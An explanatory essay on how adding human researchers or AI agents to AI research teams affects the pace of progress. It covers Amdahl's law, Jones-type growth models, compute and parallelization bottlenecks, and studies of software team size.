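# Returns to adding researchers or AI agents to AI research teams

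## What a larger research team can and cannot speed up

Artificial intelligence improves partly because companies buy more computers and partly because researchers find better ways to build and train models. The researchers' part is called AI research and development, or AI R&D. It requires research labour, which is the thinking, coding and analysis that go into a new method. People once supplied all of this labour, but AI agents now supply a growing share. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a code editor and a terminal to complete a task over many steps, and a company can start as many agents as its computers can run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had the equivalent of a research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

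Doubling the size of a research team rarely doubles its output. People spend time in meetings and training new colleagues, and they sometimes solve a problem that another group has already solved. Agents may avoid some of this extra work, but a two-week training run takes just as long whether a person or an agent starts it.

### How a research result comes about

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a company that builds the most capable AI models into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is based on O∗NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. O∗NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to show which parts of AI research a machine could do.

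A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. Someone has to decide whether the idea deserves time and computers that other projects could use. That decision depends more on judgement than on hours of work, and people still make it at OpenAI. The next step is to design the experiment, which means choosing how big a model to test on, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. People and agents can both work on the design, and it uses very little computing power.

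Building, which means writing code and preparing datasets, used to take up most of the working day. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggest that coding and debugging take much more of a project's time than forming hypotheses and planning, even for senior people. Those interviews predate today's coding agents, and building is the phase where agents can most obviously replace human hours.

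Running an experiment mostly takes computing power and time. A small experiment may need only one command. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers running a large one have to spread the work efficiently over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes intervene during the run. Extra labour can save a run from crashing, but it does much less to shorten a run that is going well.

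People and agents then analyze the results, looking for patterns across runs and trying to work out whether the new data order helped or the improvement was due to chance. This can take a long time even when they work quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change actually improved a model among the practical bottlenecks that benchmarks miss. Finally, the team shares the finding so that others can use it, challenge it or stop working on the same thing, and someone decides what to try next.

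OpenAI notes that a failure anywhere in this loop can hold up the whole loop. The better data order does not help the company until an evaluation can detect the gain, the infrastructure can support a test at scale, and someone has put it into the main training run.

The list has weaknesses. Epoch AI rated every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement) and calls the ratings quite subjective. An online essay, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, also objects that big projects contain "dark matter", work that fits no category. Agents may also make some tasks pointless; for example, they may not need to write each other memos.

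### More workers, faster workers, better workers

The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* distinguishes between increasing the number, speed and quality of researchers. A company with a thousand researchers could hire a thousand more. Hypothetically, it could instead have the same thousand think, type and talk twice as fast. It could also bring its typical researcher up to the level of its best one.

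Making researchers faster helps more than increasing their number by the same factor. One worker at ten times normal speed can do the work of ten ordinary workers by taking their tasks in turn, without meetings to divide them up, but ten ordinary workers can't match the fast one on a chain of tasks where each depends on the last. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by an AI safety group about a model from the AI company Anthropic, defines two ways to measure how much AI helps a company, both by comparison with having no AI help. AI gives a "serial labor acceleration" of X if the company would be equally happy with staff who do everything X times faster, including meetings, instead of the AI. It gives a "parallel labor acceleration" of X if the company would be equally happy with X times as many staff, with similar skills and knowledge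 of the company. Redwood Research considers the parallel kind much less useful for the same X.

Researcher quality has a different effect, because a better researcher needs fewer attempts. Suppose one person's ideas succeed one time in ten and another's one time in five. The second person needs half as many experiments per success, which saves computing power and waiting time as well as labour. According to the online comment *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, excellent choices of experiment can make up for some slowness in coding and running them, but the slowest step can still limit a complex process.

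Agents change all three at once, and unevenly. A company can run thousands of copies day and night, and they work faster than any person on some tasks, but their judgement on other tasks is still worse than a good researcher's. An outsider can therefore learn rather little from the number of agents.

### Averages, margins and activity

Suppose a team of ten makes twenty improvements a year, then grows to twenty people and makes thirty. Average output has fallen from 2 improvements per person to 1.5. But a manager deciding whether to hire needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra progress from one more researcher, agent or dollar. Here the ten new people added ten improvements, or one each. A manager who relied on the average would expect fifteen improvements from the next ten hires and would probably get fewer.

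The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Output per team member can fall because the team is too crowded or because the easy improvements have already been made. The second cause would have slowed a small team too, so falling output per member does not prove that a team is too big. Economists use separate exponents for the two effects, λ for the losses from crowding and β for the rising difficulty of further progress.

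Deciding what to count as output is harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sorts the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs. But more of either does not necessarily produce a better model. OpenAI had warned two months earlier that such figures are easy to gather and hard to interpret. For instance, its researchers were each running more experiments, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

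Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI is a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up a team, because the work includes things nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as a fifth version of a chart or a test of an idea the researcher thought unlikely to work. Redwood Research similarly points out that a company is not necessarily moving ten times as fast just because agents do 90% of its work.

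### Where the extra labour goes

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the pace of the whole, so adding more of anything else helps little. Large research teams have several possible bottlenecks, and some of them affect AI agents differently than human researchers.

Coordination overhead is the time and effort a team spends dividing, communicating, checking and merging work instead of doing it. Communication is the best-known part. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of fifty has 1,225. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's 1975 observation about late projects, for the claim that communication overhead grows with the square of the number of people. This is closer to a worst case, because real teams limit who talks to whom by having managers and dividing the work into parts, although that also takes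 time. Newcomers add to the overhead for a while, since somebody who knows the project has to stop working on it to teach them.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that new copies of an AI agent can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without the years of education that human researchers need. But identical knowledge also makes duplication worse. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so more effort is lost to several workers trying the same idea or finding the same thing. Trammell compares this to physics, where a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Research is unusually prone to this waste because a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, whereas a second car factory makes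 more cars.

Even when no work is duplicated, someone has to check it and fit it together. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can produce more code, experiments and decisions in need of review per hour than people do. If people remain the reviewers, their time limits the team's output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, puts the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and human review at 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, so at 0.25, producing much more code does little to make up for a shortage of human review time.

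Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is scarce among people and uncertain in agents, but it can be measured. Anthropic compared its model Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice of next step held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

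A larger team can still be limited by experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. This is distinct from the compute that runs the agents, though a company may have to take both from the same stock of chips. How much experiment compute limits progress depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Tests on small models might reveal little about what works at the largest scale, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds it unclear whether the compute that experiments need must grow along with the biggest training runs. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected extra labour to help more with small experiments, because the time spent writing code makes up most of their cost.

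Serial steps must wait for an earlier step to finish, however many workers are available. Training a model, for example, consists partly of calculations that each need the previous one's result. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Trammell also argues that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

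### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the arithmetic of such limits in 1967. He was interested in how much faster a program runs on many processors when part of it can use only one. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part that speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. Then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes twenty weeks, ten of coding and ten of waiting for training runs, so p is 0.5. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes one week, but the waiting still takes ten, so the project finishes in eleven weeks. In the formula, this is a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Making the coding a hundred times faster raises the speedup to 1.98, and it can't exceed 2 however fast the coding gets.

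Waiting took up half of the project before the tenfold gain and now takes up ten weeks out of eleven. OpenAI expects a similar shift in research generally, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* applies Amdahl's law to AI agents. Agents take the place of processors, routine subtasks speed up as agents are added, and new work that requires human thought stays slow. If anything, the law overestimates how much large teams speed up work, because it leaves out the time spent on communication and synchronisation. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes this omission for computer processors. For example, ten programmers who spend part of each day agreeing on who does what will need more than a tenth of the time one programmer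 would take to finish the same coding.

But Amdahl's law is too strict in another way, because it treats the bottleneck as completely rigid. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much AI speeds up a field using three factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law has variables for only the first two, p and s. It calculates the speedup as if researchers with very fast coding would go on working exactly as before and spend ten weeks out of eleven waiting for runs to finish.

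Researchers would probably start another project while a training run is in progress. A researcher whose projects each need one week of coding and a ten-week training run can keep eleven going and finish about one a week, where she used to finish one every twenty weeks. Some of that gain was always available, since she could have run two projects at once without any agents. But eleven overlapping projects mean ten training runs in progress at any time. If the company has enough computers for only one, she finishes a project every ten weeks, a speedup of 2, and is limited by compute instead of her own waiting. If each project depends on the result of the one before, she cannot overlap them at all, and five take 55 weeks instead of 100, the same speedup of 1.8 as for a single project.

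She could also use the faster coding to shorten the waits. Suppose that doing twice as much coding, to build better tests and tools that stop a hopeless run early, would cut the waiting from ten weeks to five. At the new speed, the extra coding takes one more week. The project then takes seven weeks, which is nearly 2.9 times the original speed and well above the supposed maximum of 2. People who run real experiments disagree about whether such savings are possible. In Forethought's interviews, researchers said that abundant AI labour might make early stopping, constant monitoring and the removal of subtle bugs routine. Some of them expected a small effect, while others thought it could be very significant.

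## Economic models of more researchers, more agents and fixed compute

Amdahl's law describes one project with a fixed list of steps. To study how fast a whole technology improves, economists use growth models, which relate the pace of progress to the amount of research. They developed these models for human researchers, but the same equations work when agents supply some or all of the research labour. The models' predictions differ most when labour grows a hundredfold or more while the stock of computers stays the same.

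### The Jones-type law

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (He is a different economist from Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2025 paper on AI in research.) A common way to write it is

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI and uses A for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a new method trains an equally good AI model with half the computing power. The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises in a year. E is research input, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant covering everything else that affects their productivity.

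The exponent λ, for crowding, sets how much the pace responds to a larger team. Doubling the research input doubles the pace if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6. The exponent β, for rising difficulty, sets how much progress slows as A increases. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a given team can achieve by about 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI companies have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

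Suppose a company goes overnight from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 100,000. A has not had time to change, so the pace rises by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100 at λ = 1, about 16 at λ = 0.6 and about 6 at λ = 0.4. At λ = 0.4, the average researcher contributes about 6% as much as before. One more researcher would add only about 2.5% of the earlier average, because the marginal return in this formula is always λ times the average.

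If the team then stays the same size, the growth rate falls back towards its old level, because improvements get harder to find as A rises. It reaches that level when A^β has risen by the same factor as E^λ, which means that A has risen by a factor of 100^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software R&D. At r = 1, the enlarged team improves the technology a hundredfold before growth returns to its old rate. At r = 0.5 the improvement is tenfold, and at r = 1.5 it is a thousandfold.

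Keeping the pace constant therefore takes a growing team. The boost from a larger E cancels the drag from a higher A when A grows r times as fast as E. Researchers can thus estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of a technology by the past growth rate of the research that went into it. Cunningham and colleagues show that this method is exact only when the pace of progress has been constant. They think a constant pace is a reasonable approximation for AI's past, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

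The result also depends on what counts as research input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that r is lower when only some inputs grow than when labour, data and compute all grow together. A value of r estimated from a period when companies were both hiring people and buying chips could therefore be too high for a period when only the number of agents grows.

Even a perfect measurement of r would leave λ and β unknown. If both exponents equal 1 in one field and 0.4 in another, r is 1 in both. With steadily growing teams, technology would grow at the same rate as research input in either field. But a hundredfold jump in research input would speed up the first field a hundredfold and the second only sixfold. A company about to start a large number of agents needs to know λ, and it can't work that out from long-run growth rates alone.

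### When the research improves the researchers

So far, E has been a number that the company chooses. If agents do the research, E also depends on A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. In a model by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of copies of an AI researcher that a fixed amount of computing power can run. If agents do all the research, then E = mA, where m is the number of agents the company could run when A was 1. Putting this into the Jones-type law gives

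growth rate of A = k × (mA)^λ × A^(−β) = k × m^λ × A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines whether growth speeds up or slows. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates even with no new people or chips. If λ is smaller, each improvement adds some agents but not enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, so growth slows. Dividing both sides of λ > β by β gives the equivalent condition r > 1, where r = λ/β.

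For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 15%. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. The intervals keep shrinking by the same ratio, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months, which economists call a singularity. With the two exponents swapped, r is 0.67, and the doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months. When the exponents are equal, every doubling takes 12 months.

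Crowding affects how quickly growth accelerates, even when r stays the same. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, r is again 1.5, but each doubling raises the growth rate by 26%, and the infinite series of doublings takes 58 months instead of 93.

No real technology improves infinitely, so the formula must fail before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration could come in spurts. For instance, some programs already use half of a chip's maximum speed and can only get twice as fast. Or suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents are good at improving only one. The total cost then can't fall by more than half until agents learn to improve the other.

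Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that acceleration could nevertheless happen, based on empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome the diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on both r and how much usable research input a better algorithm provides. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises research input by s%, where s was 1 in the calculation above. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(sλ−β), and progress accelerates only if s × r is above 1. If s is 0.5, r has to be above 2.

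Cunningham and colleagues divide s into two steps. A more efficient algorithm produces a more capable model, and a more capable model adds to the company's research effort. They consider the second step the hardest part of the calculation to measure, and they roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Several things could keep s below 1, or push it towards zero as agents multiply, including a shortage of experiments, tasks that only people can do, and the difficulty of dividing up the work.

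### Labour with a fixed amount of experiment compute

The Jones-type law has only one research input. Some forecasters count only experiment compute as research input, in which case extra agents do nothing at all, while others count only labour. Whitfill and Wu include both and combine them in a constant-elasticity production function, a standard formula in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other:

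F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F replaces E in the Jones-type law. K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether people or agents supply it. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. At σ = 1 the exponents involve a division by zero, so economists use the formula's limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

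σ could plausibly be high or low. With more labour, a team can design its experiments more carefully, choose better ones and try ideas out on small models before using much computing power, which would make σ high. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a test that uses a lot of computing power, however much thought has gone into them, which would make σ low.

With equal weights (γ = 0.5), compute fixed and both inputs starting at 1, more labour raises research input by the following factors.

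| σ | Labour doubled | Labour up tenfold | Labour up a hundredfold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). A hundredfold increase in labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, which is also what Amdahl's law gives for a project that spends half its time waiting. Even infinitely many agents would only double research input. The limit also depends on γ, the weight on compute. If γ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be 10.

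The first column shows why σ is hard to estimate from experience. If a company doubled its staff without buying chips, its research input would rise by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.5 across this range of σ, and it could easily mistake that difference for ordinary variation. But with a hundredfold increase in staff, research input would be fifteen times as large at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5. For American research in general, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, put the elasticity of substitution between labour and research capital at 0.7–0.8. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research input roughly four- or fivefold.

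Crowding then further reduces the effect on the pace of progress, because the Jones-type law raises F to the power λ. At λ = 0.6, the hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast when σ is 0.5, 4 times as fast when σ is 1 and 7.7 times as fast when σ is 2.

The elasticity also changes the condition for acceleration when agents do the research. For σ above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition is still r > 1. At σ = 1, a 1% rise in labour raises research input by only (1−γ)%, so the condition is (1−γ) × r > 1, and with equal weights r has to exceed 2. For σ below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. A human team of constant size would then already produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If β isn't negative, a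 σ below 1 still allows a large speedup, but only up to a limit.

All of this assumes that a given amount of computing power stays equally useful for experiments as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model drops this assumption and replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the largest scale:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute of the largest model

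Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000. When the largest model uses ten times more training compute and research compute stays the same, the company can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they increase effective research compute and effective training compute equally.

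Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends heavily on which version is used. It is about 2.6 with raw compute and about zero with near-frontier experiments. Agents could get around the shortage by becoming better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which would raise x. Without that skill, extra agents would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

A fixed amount of training compute could weaken the loop at another point. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the level of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves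 capability at 10,000. Agents could then keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable until the company had more chips.

A successful AI company can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models this with an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research, alongside a technological loop, in which advances in one area of research help others. The two can reinforce each other, so growth can accelerate even where neither loop would be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Tadepalli considers chips unlikely to be part of the loop on the short timescales that worry people, and so holds compute fixed.

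### Tasks that only people can do

The Jones-type law adds researchers together as if they were interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem applies to AI agents, because a company can run a million copies of a weak agent and still have none that can do the hardest part of the job.

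Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks. Agents can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. A company with L people can let agents take over the automated tasks and move its staff to the remaining ones. Even if agents were free and unlimited, research output could not exceed

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another, and is below 1. At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks raises the limit to 4 times what the people could do alone, automating 90% raises it to 100 times, and automating 99% to 10,000 times. Amdahl's law would give 2, 10 and 100. Tadepalli's limits are higher because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

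But a company may not have enough labour to reach the higher limit. Suppose it has 1,000 people and enough chips to run agents that do the work of another 9,000. Once agents can do 90% of the tasks, the company can use all of this labour, and its research capacity is that of 10,000 people. If the agents then learn to do 99% of the tasks, the company gains nothing immediately, since it has to spread the same chips over more tasks. To increase its capacity, it also needs agents that do more work with the same chips.

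For progress to accelerate indefinitely in this model, two ratios must both exceed 1:

λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β)

The exponent η is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases the work that agents do per unit of compute. The exponent μ is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, η = 1, μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the efficiency ratio is 1.5, which looks high enough for progress to accelerate, but the capability ratio is only 0.6. Progress might speed up for a while and would then slow down as the remaining human tasks took up a growing share of the effort.

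In Tadepalli's model, acceleration doesn't require full automation. People can keep some tasks forever, provided their share of tasks shrinks fast enough. This makes the model easier to apply to today's companies than models that start when AI does everything. However, it leaves out experiment compute, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still lack the compute to run enough experiments.

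### A ceiling on how much work can go on at once

With full automation and plenty of compute, all of these models still imply that a company could reach any pace of progress by adding researchers. Even at λ = 0.4, having about 32 million times the original number of researchers would make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell considers this implausible and uses the example of the robot factory to explain why.

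His alternative model, published in July 2026, adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, carry it out side by side, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which let a group of AI agents work on one project together. The central rule is

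usable research input = the smaller of raw research input and the ceiling that parallelization technology sets

Suppose today's methods can use at most 50,000 researchers on a problem, and λ is 0.6. Going from 1,000 researchers to 50,000 makes progress about 10 times faster, as in the Jones-type law. With a million researchers, progress would be about 63 times faster under the Jones-type law, but still only about 10 times faster with the ceiling. The sharp cut-off is a simplification, since real teams would probably approach such a limit gradually, with each new agent adding a little less.

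The ceiling is not a permanent physical limit. Better tools raise it, and research produces better tools. What happens after full automation therefore depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the conventional result holds.
- It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
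- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 gives a rough idea of how much the difference matters, although the numbers are illustrative and not Trammell's. Each 1% rise in A raises raw research input by 1%. If it also raises the ceiling by 1%, the first three doublings of A take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, as before, and the singularity arrives in less than 8 years. If the ceiling rises by only 0.8%, the doublings take 12, 11.4 and 10.7 months, and the singularity arrives after more than 18 years. If the ceiling rises by two thirds of a percent, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, every doubling takes 12 months. If it rises by less than that, growth slows, which is not among the three cases.

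Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell believes that methods of dividing up research have usually improved quickly enough that the number of researchers was the tighter limit. If he is right, the data contain little evidence about the ceiling. Similarly, sales records from a restaurant that has never been full show how much each customer spends but not how many customers it can seat.

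Historical data can still rule out acceleration. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, r is below 1, and neither the conventional model nor Trammell's predicts an explosion on fixed inputs. If algorithms have improved faster, the conventional model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's allows either outcome. This weakens the Forethought report's argument from past growth rates but doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to how confidently people predict one, and especially to their predictions of when it will happen.

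More direct evidence could come from giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, as Trammell proposes. The fixed period helps separate crowding from rising difficulty. The history of a contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun might also help. Separate teams could have found improvements that work independently of one another at the same time, but an improvement that only works on top of an earlier one probably had to be found after it.

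### More agents or smarter agents

Replacing people with agents should considerably increase the number of researchers a project can use, since new agents have the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as existing ones and need no onboarding. Trammell expects this to be a large, one-time jump.

Suppose the change raises the ceiling from 50,000 researchers to the equivalent of 5 million. A company that starts with 50,000 agents and doubles their number every six months reaches the new ceiling in a little over three years. After that, it can use more agents only as fast as it learns to organise them, which is itself a research problem.

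Even with many more chips, a company could not skip the serial steps in training by trying every possible model at once. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to learn from some experiments before they can choose the next ones.

Agents also still tend to share biases, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. He expects it to be temporary, since developers can alter an artificial neural network much more easily than a human brain. With enough investment in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and in agents that keep learning as they work, a team of agents could eventually think more diversely than a human team of the same size. This diversity would probably make the agents harder to coordinate, because they would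 no longer all start with the same knowledge.

Critics often object that these models measure the number of researchers, when the important change will be in their quality. The best AI researchers might become so much better than people that no number of human researchers could match a month of their work. Economists have data on what happens when a field hires more people of roughly the usual ability, but almost none on researchers far outside the human range, so λ, β and the ceiling might all be misleading for such researchers.

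The strength of this reply depends on where intelligence enters the equations. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' formulas, a more capable agent counts as several ordinary ones. If that is all intelligence does, smarter agents add to raw research input, and Trammell's ceiling limits them as it would a larger team. But intelligence might instead raise k, the amount of progress that comes from each unit of usable research input. If a company has already reached the ceiling, agents whose experiments succeed twice as often could double its pace without more agents or experiments. Smarter agents might also raise the ceiling, by building better simulators or finding ways to divide work that people had thought indivisible.

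Trammell accepts that agents could become more intelligent much faster than people can, and that this could accelerate research. He treats this separately from growth in the number of agents, which his ceiling applies to and which most existing models treat as the main effect of automation. He adds that agents, unlike people, presumably won't leave to start a rival company, and according to some growth models this could speed up progress further.

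Greater intelligence has limits too, at least for a fixed kind of experiment. If one experiment in five succeeds today, choosing experiments perfectly would cut the number needed per success by only a factor of five. Any further gain would have to come from more valuable ideas or faster experiments. A more intelligent agent also usually has to be trained before it can help, and training has its own serial steps. How far better ideas can make up for these delays depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call "the returns to intelligence", which they consider too poorly understood to settle on a formula.

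## Studies of software teams as headcount grows

Growth models use λ for how much a larger team adds, but its value must be estimated from data. Software projects are a good source of that data because version control records who changed which line of code and when. Much of AI research also consists of writing software, although these records contain little about the rest of it, such as choosing experiments.

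### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of the operating system OS/360 at IBM. When it fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he generalised this experience into Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

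In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training, a larger team has to spend more time communicating, and some tasks can't be divided.

Training alone can be enough to make added people delay a project. Suppose ten programmers have 30 person-months of work left, which would take them three months. Their manager adds five people. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up all of one experienced programmer's time, so the team completes only 10 person-months of work. All fifteen then need another month and ten days for the remaining 20, and the project finishes ten days later than it would have without the newcomers. If 60 person-months had been left, adding the same five people would have made the project finish about three weeks earlier. Brooks's law is about projects near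 their end, and it doesn't imply that a large team is slower than a small one from the start.

Communication still takes time after the newcomers are trained. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 pairs and a team of fifty has 1,225, about 27 times as many with five times the staff. If every pair had to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person would spend a little over two hours a week talking in the team of ten and more than twelve in the team of fifty. With a 40-hour week, the team's total time left for other work would peak at about 80 people and fall to zero at 161.

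Real teams avoid most of these conversations by dividing the software into modules, which are parts that interact only in agreed ways. Fifty people could work in ten groups of five, each with its own module and a leader who talks to the other nine leaders. That leaves 100 pairs within the groups and 45 among the leaders, or 145 instead of 1,225. The reduction depends on how well the modules fit the work, because a change that affects several modules requires more people to talk across groups. Brooks also recommended "surgical teams", in which a few specialists make most of the changes and everyone else supports them.

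### Increasing or decreasing returns in open-source projects

Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project's code, and the project's public history records each set of changes that developers submit, called a commit. Two research teams at ETH Zurich used these histories to estimate how output grows with team size. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the team, while *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) found that it grew much more slowly.

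| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 popular projects with at least 50 contributors |
| Team size | Developers active in a 5-day window | Developers active in the past 295 days |
| Output | Commits in the same 5 days | Commits, and characters changed, in 7 days |
| Exponent for total output | About 4/3 | 0.25 for commits, 0.14 for characters |

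The exponent plays the same role as λ, but for code output instead of technological progress. Doubling the number of active developers multiplies output by 2.5 if the exponent is 4/3, but raises it by only 10% if the exponent is 0.14.

Sornette and colleagues proposed two mechanisms for increasing returns. First, one commit can prompt another, for example when a developer notices a bug in new code and fixes it. Second, most contributors do little and a few do an enormous amount, so a larger group is more likely to include one of those few. Average output can then rise with group size even if nobody makes anybody else more productive. Copies of one AI model presumably differ less than volunteers do, so they would gain less from the second mechanism.

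Even in this study, the effect weakened in larger projects and appeared mostly in those with no more than 30 to 40 developers. Because the window was short, shared deadlines could also explain the effect. In the week before a release, more developers may be active and each may commit more often.

Scholtes and colleagues used the longer window for team size because fewer than 10% of developers returned after 295 days without a commit. This means the team includes many people who are inactive in any given week. Output per member fell by about 45% with each doubling of the team, but output per active developer fell by about 22%, which implies that doubling the membership raised the number of people active in a week by only about 40%. A company that pays its staff to work every week would probably lose less than 45% of output per member with each doubling.

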